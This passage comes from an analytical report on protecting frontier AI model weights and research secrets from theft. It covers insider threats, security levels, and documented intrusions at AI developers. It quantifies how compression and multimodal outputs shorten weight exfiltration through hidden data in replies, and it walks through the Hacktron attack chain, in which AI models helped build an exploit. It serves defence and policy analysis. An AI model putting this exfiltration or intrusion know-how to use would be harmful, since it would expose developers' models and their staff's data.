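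RAND's experts disagreed about how well output limits work in practice. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. A tight cap is workable for a research network that returns short answers but not for a public service that generates video, so the two groups may have had different uses in mind.

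### How compression helps a thief

The calculation also depends on how small a thief can make the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied a thief who has already broken into the servers that run a model and can read its weights. The remaining task is to get them out inside ordinary replies to accounts that the thief controls. Their formula for the number of days this takes is

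T = Mc / (ENs)

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of their data that can carry hidden material. If the developer has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues set these values with GPT-4 in mind, assuming 1.8 trillion weights of two bytes each, up to 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of up to one tenth, and a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day. The following table applies their formula at the upper limits.

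| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Thief's chance of success | Time at 1/32 of the size | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | over 99.9% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

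Stealing the weights through a service that produces only text is nearly hopeless without compression but likely to succeed with it. A thief hardly needs compression if the service also produces audio or video. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce sound and pictures, and tightly limiting the data that passes between them.

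Better monitoring helps most when the theft is slow. If the developer's daily chance of noticing rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed with compressed weights and text alone falls from 83 to 15 percent. With one image per user, it falls only from 99.6 to about 96 percent, because the theft takes less than four days.

The probabilities in the table assume that a thief has already broken in, so they are far higher than the chance that someone steals a model in a given year. The detection rate is a guess, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not account for the fact that a thief who moves more data may be easier to notice, so the fastest thefts look safer for the thief than they would be.

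Measurements by Brown and colleagues give some idea of how much compression is realistic. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged file and repair it later with further training, which costs much less than training a new model. The researchers tried this on two small open models, which normally use 16 bits per weight, and checked the repaired versions with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

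| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost little at 1.15 bits, about a fourteenth of its original size. The larger one lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. We can infer little from either result about a frontier model, which is hundreds of times larger and which buyers value for harder tasks than those in this test. The paper also suggests that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink to a 160th of its size. That figure is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the compressed model worked.

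The table of theft times assumes compression to half a bit per weight, slightly further than the level at which the small model had lost eight points. At 1.15 bits, the text-only theft would take about 430 days and succeed 65 percent of the time. The 1 TB example changes less, because its file uses one byte per weight and is already half the usual size. At 1.15 bits per weight, the file would shrink to about 144 GB, and a limit of 10 GB a day would delay the thief by 14 days instead of 100. A developer should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest useful version of the model rather than the file on its disks.

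Brown and colleagues tested three defences built into the weights. They first trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder, which would add about a day to the 14 days.

They also tried changing the weights at regular intervals, without affecting the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker who knows this can convert the pieces back to a common form. In their test, a single converted layer became useful again after a few dozen training steps, though restoring a whole model at once was much harder. CloakLM reshuffles memory locations rather than the weights, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to test any shuffling defence against an attacker who expects it.

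Brown and colleagues favour forensic watermarks. The developer makes tiny changes to the weights that encode when and where a particular copy was in use. Anyone who later finds a stolen model can read the watermark and learn which data centre it came from. Adding a watermark to a single layer took a tenth of a second, and Brown and colleagues could still read it without error after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens. That was a mild test, because their own method for repairing the small compressed model used a billion tokens, and they didn't try to remove the watermark deliberately. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it takes so little time to add that it is still worth having, because it could help a developer find and fix the security flaw.

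### Guarded buildings and sealed hardware

A network egress limit does not stop someone from walking out with the weights on a disk, and a 1 TB disk fits in a pocket. At SL3, RAND therefore asks for guarded or locked data centres and regular searches for intruders and unknown devices. At SL4, nobody may bring electronic devices near the weights. These rules slow down repairs, which are frequent in a large data centre, because technicians need permission and often an escort.

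SL5 also covers the faint radio waves that computers give off, which can pass through walls and reveal what the computers are processing. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded rooms. The machines that handle the most sensitive models would also sit in shielded racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. Two authorised people must always be present. Even so, a guard may take a bribe, or someone may have tampered with a chip before delivery.

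The strongest protection would be hardware that never gives out the weights. Banks and other companies already use hardware security modules, sealed devices that hold a secret key and perform calculations with it but have no command for revealing it. RAND recommended developing something similar for AI. The device would take a prompt and return a reply, and it would erase or lock the weights if someone opened it. Even an administrator with full control of the surrounding computers could not copy the model. A tamper-proof module of this kind ranked eighth in importance in the survey by Gekker and colleagues.

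Building a sealed device for model weights is much harder than building the module a bank uses to protect its keys. A key takes up a few dozen bytes, while a large model fills the memory of many chips that constantly exchange data, so the seal has to cover all the chips and their connections. Model designs change, so a device that is too specialised may not run the next model. The developer also needs a safe way to move the weights from the training system into the device. Someone could still copy the model through its replies, and a hidden flaw added at the factory could defeat the design.

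If such hardware worked, it would ease the conflict between security and sales more than any other measure here, because a developer could serve customers from thousands of machines without exposing the weights to theft on each one.

### The SL5 Standard

Reaching SL5 takes years of preparation. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published the first draft of its standard a year later. It consulted security staff from frontier developers, including the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, though being named in the draft does not mean they endorse it. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

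The draft describes two nested areas. The outer one is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system, where staff and AI models do research. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and the programs that need direct access to them. Special hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Developers can reduce the amount they send out by including only the models' final answers and leaving out their long chains of reasoning. Experiments designed by AI models run outside the enclaves, on restricted machines, so that they can proceed quickly using code that people have not fully reviewed.

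The limit also constrains the developer. Each enclave has to fit within one site, and anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted disks. At 10 GB a day, sending a 1 TB version of a model to another site over the network would take 100 days, as long as it would take a thief to steal it. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, and the only alternative in the draft is a speculative one in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day.

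Developers have to plan the security of their buildings first. The walls, floor and ceiling of a protected area must form a continuous barrier, and the radio shielding and separate power supply should be part of the original construction. Adding these to a working data centre would probably mean shutting down much of it. Security features are even harder to add to chips. Features such as a built-in identity key and memory that the host cannot read must be in the design before the manufacturer finalises it for production. A developer that waits until it feels threatened can buy only chips with the security features that chip makers chose to include years earlier.

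This plan suits a company under release pressure fairly well. Shielded buildings and better chips cost money but barely slow today's research, so a developer can order them without falling behind. The measures that do slow research, such as the ban on writing code next to the weights, can wait until the developer decides to activate SL5. The risk is that it will make that decision when the race is closest and six months of disruption would set it back the most.

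The draft sets no number for the egress limit and assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It leaves open whether any encrypted long-distance connection can withstand the best state attackers, and whether suitable chips will be available in time. It also expresses doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

The standard's largest gap is that it covers only internal use. It is written for a developer that is close to automating its own research and gains more from running its model internally than from selling it. A company that still depends on sales would have to keep its best model off the market or run it outside the SL5 network. Meeting the 2028 or 2029 target would not guarantee that such a company's public service is secure.

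### The record of lost weights

The International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights as of December 2025. The best-known security case since then is the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, published by NDTV, describes accusations about a hidden recording device and searches for internal documents, but none about stolen weights.

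Copies of Meta's LLaMA leaked online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024, in both cases after the developer had shared the model with outsiders. RAND counts these as one certain and one arguable case of a leading model of its time leaking permanently. Central storage, two-person approval and egress limits at the developer would not have prevented either leak, because outsiders already had copies. A watermark unique to each recipient might have shown who leaked them.

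Both leaks became known because someone made the files public. A state or rival company that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer might never notice, or might notice and keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. The absence of reported frontier model thefts is therefore decent evidence that nobody has stolen and published one, but much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one secretly.

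The absence of reported thefts is weaker evidence that none has happened if few thefts become public. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that model weights had been secretly stolen. If 90 percent of such thefts became public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If only 10 percent became public, it should fall only to about 18 percent. Nobody outside the intelligence services, and perhaps nobody inside them, has a good basis for choosing between those two disclosure rates.

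The record is even weaker evidence of which defences work. Defences may have stopped serious attempts, or the most capable attackers may not yet have made stealing weights a priority. Research secrets may also have been easier to get, or the available open models may have been good enough for most thieves. A developer can learn more by hiring experts to try to steal its weights, which RAND recommends from SL3 onward, than from the number of years without a known theft.

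## Insiders and internal access

An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier's worker who misuses legitimate access or is exploited by someone else. No employee is confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. But in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing designs for the machines that train AI models, and that October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recorder hidden in a conference room. Insiders are especially dangerous to research secrets, because researchers have to read and discuss them to do their jobs.

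### How an insider becomes a threat

Some insiders steal for their own gain. An engineer may take files to a new employer, use them to start a company or sell them. Leaks are hard to prevent when employees leave because they still remember what they worked on after returning their laptops.

A rival or a state may also recruit someone who had no plan to steal by offering money or a senior post, or by appealing to loyalty. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* mentions the 2022 conviction of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter worker who spied for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. If persuasion fails, the recruiter may turn to blackmail or threats. The RAND catalogue also includes seduction and agents who apply for jobs in order to steal.

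An insider's access can also be stolen without the insider knowing. Someone who takes over an employee's account can open whatever the employee can, and the company's systems record a normal login. The security company Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems (Reuters investigation, in The Indian Express, November 2026). OpenAI said it had thanked the researchers and taken steps against similar attacks.

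These routes overlap. The Google engineer wanted to run his own company and also applied to a Chinese government talent recruitment program, so a company that looked only for greed or only for foreign loyalty would have missed part of his motive.

### Why broad access helps every attacker

Suppose each employee with access to a secret has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing it, giving it up under pressure or losing control of their account. If n employees have access and these events are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the secret in a given year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

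| Employees who can read the secret | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and a real attacker would do better than chance by choosing whom to approach. If 3,000 people can open a file, the attacker needs only one who has debts, resents the company or reuses passwords. The compromises are also not fully independent, since one flaw in the login system could expose hundreds of accounts at once.

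Giving all employees access to a secret can be a mistake even when the company is right to trust them, because any outsider who can bribe, threaten, deceive or impersonate one of them can then get it too.

### Why research secrets are harder to confine than weights

A developer can keep its weights only on servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that any company could confine its research secrets in the same way. A training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who devised it. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people to reveal the recipe, and a defence against one of these methods does not stop the others.

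Four properties determine how exposed a secret is. The first is size, because one person can memorise a short idea but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is how many people need the secret for their work, since a method that improves every model has to reach the engineers who build and run those models. The third is where the secret is kept, which may be a code file or a slide shown to managers. The fourth is whether outsiders can work it out from a released model's behaviour, as they can with some methods even if the staff are loyal.

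The RAND researchers recommend dividing research into compartments so that fewer people know the whole of anything important. They did not write separate rules for each type of secret, or for each stage from training to sale as the earlier report did for weights, because the same secret may be in several forms and places at once. The experts they consulted strongly agreed on this approach, and on treating insiders and human spying as primary risks.

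### Limiting access and what it costs

RAND's security levels for research secrets are progressively stricter. The table shows some of what each level adds for staff and their access.

| Level | Access to research | Monitoring | Rules for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Basic network protection | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
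| 3 | Named compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement | Software that looks for unusual behaviour and blocks sensitive data from leaving | Screening of new hires, spot checks, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Encryption between compartments; two people needed to open the most sensitive work | False details planted to trace leaks | Reporting of relationships, limits on foreign travel, compulsory holidays |
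| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No major addition | Government-style clearance, no remote work on secrets, possibly living on site |

Under least privilege, people get only the access that their current task requires. At level 3, an engineer who needs special permissions for a repair has them only while doing the repair. A thief who hijacks the engineer's account at any other time can therefore reach much less.

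Restricting internal access is difficult because researchers often don't know what they need until they have seen it. Someone investigating a failed training run may find the cause in another team's data code, which they would never have thought to request. Waiting for access also slows work. If 500 researchers each lose two hours a week to access requests, the company loses the work of 25 full-time people.

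Compartments limit how much one insider can take. Suppose a company divides 1,000 researchers into 20 compartments of 50, and each researcher has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing something in a year. The chance that someone in the company does so is still 63 percent, but the chance for any particular compartment is only about 5 percent. Compartments don't limit anyone who belongs to all 20, such as a senior researcher or a system administrator. At level 4, the operating system therefore stops even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another.

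Compartments can cause teams to duplicate each other's work or miss it. Two teams may spend months and many chips on the same bad idea because the first to see it fail cannot tell the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the level 5 ban on working across top compartments particularly hard for AI research, which often advances by combining findings from different areas.

Two-person approval works well for rare actions, such as moving the weights, but badly for everyday reading. If 500 researchers each open ten sensitive documents a day, their colleagues have to approve 5,000 requests a day, and most will soon approve them without looking. Even a careful approver cannot stop a colleague from remembering a document and describing it to someone else. The rule makes most sense for bulk downloads and for the few secrets that hardly anyone needs to see.

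Logging records who opened or copied what, and software can compare each person's activity with their usual pattern. This deters some thieves and helps investigators afterward, but it produces many false alarms. If one of 3,000 employees is a thief and the software flags 1 percent of honest employees each month, investigators have about 30 innocent people to look into, whether or not it also flags the thief. A curious researcher who reads widely looks much like a spy, and staff who know this may stop reading widely. Monitoring may also frighten employees who want to report a safety problem, so it matters that RAND's whistleblower protection comes at level 2, before the heavier surveillance.

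Compulsory holidays are a cheaper form of monitoring. Whoever covers for an absent employee may notice transfers or permissions that make no sense.

Staff vetting can catch a false identity or undisclosed ties to a rival, but a check at hiring does little to predict what someone will do three years later. Stricter checks slow recruitment, and a company that excluded foreign nationals would lose many loyal researchers and still miss citizens who steal for money. The level 4 rules on travel, relationships and publication are highly intrusive. Researchers who dislike them can join a rival that has none, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others to adopt them first.

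### OpenAI's shared code and documents

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters for the investigation in The Indian Express that anyone with access to the single repository holding most of the company's code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the messaging service Slack. Some employees had warned managers about such arrangements for years.

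A shared repository lets engineers reuse each other's code, fix a fault everywhere at once and see whether a change breaks another project. Its openness also helps new staff learn quickly. Splitting the repository would make all of this slower for the people who build the next model.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models. Both the company and one of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive research.

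The two accounts are compatible, since a company can keep most of its code in one place and its most valuable code elsewhere. Nobody outside the company can check how much valuable code remains in the shared part. But the shared part was clearly worth protecting, and Hacktron said it was among the systems its researchers had reached through employees' accounts.

### How AI search removes the protection of volume

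Reuters noted that the repository was dense and complicated, which may once have put off some attackers. If it has 50 million lines and a skilled engineer can read 1,000 an hour, reading everything would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. If a line averages ten tokens and a model costs $2 per million tokens, the model could read the whole repository for about $1,000. It would make mistakes, but it could point the thief to the few dozen files worth checking.

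Search also reduces how much a thief has to take. A thief who doesn't know what matters has to copy everything, which may trigger an alarm. With a good search tool, the thief can take a few pages or just read the answer on a screen, and an egress limit designed for terabytes of weights won't stop either.

An insider may also use the company's own AI assistant, which bypasses internal access restrictions unless it searches only the files that the user could already open. Even then, the assistant can take documents that are harmless on their own, such as a list of meeting rooms, the executives' travel plans and the names of visitors, and combine them into sensitive information in seconds.

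Developers could ban AI assistants, but they would lose much of the speed they need to compete. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban only coding assistants that do not run locally. Internal assistants keep a record of every question, which investigators would not have if an employee merely browsed the files.

### The Google conviction

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at his trial showed that he stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of those chips into one training system, and a custom network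 card that carries data between them. They would have helped a rival build the computing systems for frontier models, but contained no finished model.

Ding had secretly become involved with two Chinese technology companies. In June 2022, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one of them. The indictment put his pay there at $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*. The other was his own start-up, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

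Google took a long time to notice Ding's file transfers. The original indictment counted about 500 files, or only two per working day over a year. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding worked from China between October 2022 and March 2023 while a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building. Google became suspicious when he moved a batch of files to a personal account during a stay in China. Less than a week after Google asked him about the transfer, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

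Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, and then found the badge scans on its security footage, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. By then, about 19 months after the first upload, he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

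The jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Software that blocked uploads to personal accounts, a level 3 measure, would have addressed Ding's method most directly. The badge scans suggest a weakness in requiring two people to approve access. Whatever the colleague believed was going on, he or she helped Ding appear to be somewhere he was not, and might have approved a file request just as readily.

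The allegations in another prosecution involving Google are still unproven, and they have less to do with frontier models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026) charges Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor with conspiracy, theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction. Both sisters had worked at Google. Prosecutors allege that the three sent confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran. The secrets allegedly taken from Google concern the processor in its Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026).

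### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. The recorder, a model that sells for $24, was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025.

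Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used a workplace tool to find out where company leaders met, and that an AI chatbot account linked to his wife contained questions about recording sound and encrypting a memory card. The room had no camera in September, but OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. Security staff found a second, similar device in his bag later that day, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

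Another court filing alleged he had used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project there. In October they left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both.

In November, prosecutors narrowed their case against Alfozan, saying they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. But they also strengthened it at a hearing on 24 November, saying that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens from meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports both statements. Both can be true, because an engineer may hold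 confidential files for his work and may record meetings he is entitled to attend. OpenAI had found no files on the card in the hidden recorder, and in October it said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

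Restricting access to files could not have protected what people said in that room, whoever planted the recorder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend banning outside devices from secure research areas and searching for unapproved connected devices, but only at level 4 and above. Level 3 is already meant to stop insiders, among other attackers, so a developer could meet RAND's benchmark for insiders and fail to detect a $24 recorder.

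## Intrusions from outside and through suppliers

An outsider who wants a developer's secrets first needs the kind of access an insider already has. The simplest way to get it is to find or steal a credential, such as a password or an API key, which is a string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. Programmers sometimes publish API keys by accident in their code. An outsider may also find a service that the developer has left open to the internet, such as a database with no password.

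If a developer's own systems are well defended, an outsider can attack the business software that the developer rents from other companies to track sales, pay staff or record meetings. An outsider can also get in through people who work for suppliers. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) blamed a contractor and a guessable web address for the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model.

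### How connections add routes

Every rented tool keeps some of the developer's data on another company's computers. In a hypothetical case where a developer uses 60 such tools and each has a 2 percent chance per year of letting an intruder in, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 70 percent. With 20 tools, it would be about 33 percent. Security staff try to limit the number of suppliers for this reason.

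Connections between tools make each break-in more damaging. A program that transcribes meetings is more useful if it can read the calendar and post summaries to the staff messaging service, so employees let it do both. An intruder who takes over the program gets the same permissions. AI assistants need even more access to be useful. Plumb (2026) notes in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that coding agents can have broad and lasting access to a company's code, and says security teams should separate what an agent may read from what it may change.

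Release pressure may explain why these connections get little attention. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) argues that the time engineers spend hardening sales software is taken from work on the next model. This is only partly convincing, because the people who manage sales software rarely train models. The argument applies better to connections that researchers set up themselves, since removing those would slow their daily work.

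### From office systems to the weights

Office systems let many employees share information, often from anywhere. The servers that hold model weights should have their own access controls and egress limits, so that an intruder who has copied the sales records from an office system would still have to get past both to steal the weights.

To get further, the intruder needs something that both sides share, often the login system. If one system controls access to both the payroll software and the weight servers, someone who takes it over can grant themselves access to either. An IT administrator who can reset a researcher's password is nearly as useful to the intruder. Code is another link, because programs written in an office repository may later run next to the weights. An intruder who gets a malicious change past code review doesn't need to log in to the weight servers.

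Cutting these links protects the weights but does little for research secrets, many of which are already in the office systems.

### Five documented cases

| Date and developer | Entry point | What the outsider could reach | What stayed out of reach | Who found it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, OpenAI | Staff messaging system; the method is not public | Discussions of new technology, including details of GPT-4 | Systems where OpenAI builds its models | Not public | Not public |
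| January 2025, DeepSeek | Database open to the internet without a password | Users' chats, keys and internal records | Unclear, because the finders limited their search | Wiz | Unknown; the records began on 6 January |
| July 2025, xAI | Key published on GitHub | Use of at least 52 models | Weights, which such a key does not open | GitGuardian | From 13 July; the key still worked when GitGuardian gave its warning |
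| July 2026, OpenAI | Public help forum, then a flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system | Staff ChatGPT accounts and the shared code repository | Weights, which OpenAI says are not in the repository | Hacktron | About ten hours, until the researchers stopped |
| October 2026, Anthropic | Business software from other companies | Meeting transcripts, pay details, staff messages, contacts and account records | Customers' conversations, code and weights, according to Anthropic | Cathedral; Anthropic had noticed some of the activity | Anthropic says it ended access the same day |

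Most of what the public knows about the 2023 intrusion comes from two anonymous sources in a New York Times report, republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, and they saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. But a private individual can sell what they steal, and OpenAI could no longer control who received the stolen information.

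The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has since said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That account limits the scope of the intrusion, but it also means that details of GPT-4 were in channels every employee could read. After the break-in, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with board members, warning that China could infiltrate the company.

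DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made the more basic mistake of letting anyone with a browser query one of its databases. Wiz, a cloud security company, checked about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless, then found the database by looking for less common entry points on the same servers. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and API keys. Wiz had full control over it and thought an intruder might also have been able to read passwords and files from the server, but did not test this.

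The search took minutes (Fortune, 2025), so others could easily have found the database first. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so the exposure mattered mostly to its users and anyone whose keys were in the logs.

The xAI key was exposed by someone outside the company. Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), put a script containing the key on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys, sent an automatic alert. The newest model the key gave access to was four days old, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Elez's repository soon disappeared from GitHub, but TechNadu's *Marko Elez DOGE API Key Leak Exposes Access to 52 LLMs* notes that the key had still worked when the alert went out. Deleting the file does not help if someone has already copied the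 key, so the developer has to cancel the key itself.

xAI had already had one warning. On 1 May 2025, Krebs on Security reported that an xAI employee had leaked a key to private models made for SpaceX and Tesla. That key had been on GitHub for two months, according to BeyondMachines. Either key would have allowed unauthorised use and distillation.

### Hacktron's route into OpenAI

*Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, describes step by step how Hacktron's researchers hacked OpenAI, starting from its public help forum, which holds nothing very secret. The forum runs on another company's software, Discourse, which used a free program called libheif to read photos in a format common on phones. Libheif's developers had fixed a flaw in the program the year before but had not announced the change as a security fix, and the forum server still had the old version. The researchers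 uploaded a picture designed to exploit the flaw, which made the server run their commands.

This was more than a minor incident because the forum let people sign in with an OpenAI account. Each time someone did, the forum received a token, a kind of digital pass. C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude* explains that these tokens gave more access than the forum needed, including to the person's ChatGPT account and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Some of the people who had signed in were OpenAI employees, and one had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub. As proof, the researchers had that employee's Codex propose a harmless change to the shared repository, and then stopped.

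They say they did not examine OpenAI's source code. OpenAI's review found limited reads of file information and change history, which roughly fits that account. The same employee accounts could also have given access to Slack and email if their owners had connected those services.

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, found that the forum's copy of libheif lacked several security fixes but could not produce a working attack, and its successor, Opus 5, produced one. The researchers then uploaded the picture and carried out the remaining steps by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They used a version of Claude with looser restrictions for approved security researchers, so an ordinary customer might not have got the same help.

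In *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, Trent (2026) blames the outdated supplier software and the sign-in flaw more than the AI. He is right about the remedy, because if the tokens had given access only to the forum, even a perfect attack on the picture software would not have gone beyond the forum.

The $6,500 that OpenAI paid Hacktron covered only the sign-in flaw. OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, excluded tests of the forum because Discourse hosts it. Such exclusions are normal, since a company can't easily authorise attacks on someone else's servers. But attackers ignore them, so a developer may learn least about security flaws at the suppliers that attackers would try first.

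### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral Systems, a company founded in 2026 by former DOGE staff, sells AI security tools to the US government and to businesses. In early October it told Anthropic that it had got into the developer's internal systems. The public learned of this on 26 October, when the Washington Post described a draft of Cathedral's report.

The startup Cathedral says its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages through flaws in widely used business software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said Cathedral had earlier tried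 for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

The two accounts of the time can both be true, because the 12 hours cover only the agents' search, not the earlier failures. The failed attempts are some evidence that Anthropic's own software was well defended. They also show that good defences in one place can lead attackers to try a weaker one.

Anthropic says its monitoring noticed some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic also switched off the affected tools until their suppliers confirmed repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. This response was reasonable, but "some" implies that other activity went unnoticed, and Cathedral had seen confidential data before Anthropic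 stopped it.

The companies disagree most about Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral took part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and Anthropic accuses it of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Anthropic also says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral replies in its report that it kept its access to data to a minimum, as security researchers normally do. Outsiders would need the system logs to judge who is right. If Anthropic's complaint is correct, Anthropic cannot rely on Cathedral's account of what it saw, so Anthropic's statement about code and weights depends on how complete its own logs are.

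Both companies had commercial reasons to present the incident as they did. Cathedral had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming report was good advertising. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had reportedly been involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and another, Marko Elez, had leaked the xAI key. On 2 November, a week after the story appeared, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. A contract with Anthropic's main rival gives Cathedral a further interest in the dispute over the incident, though it doesn't show that the findings were wrong. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to make the incident sound small.

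The best independent opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He called the discovery serious and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but that connected applications are a problem for the whole industry. Anthropic confirms the break-in, so the main uncertainty is how much it lost.

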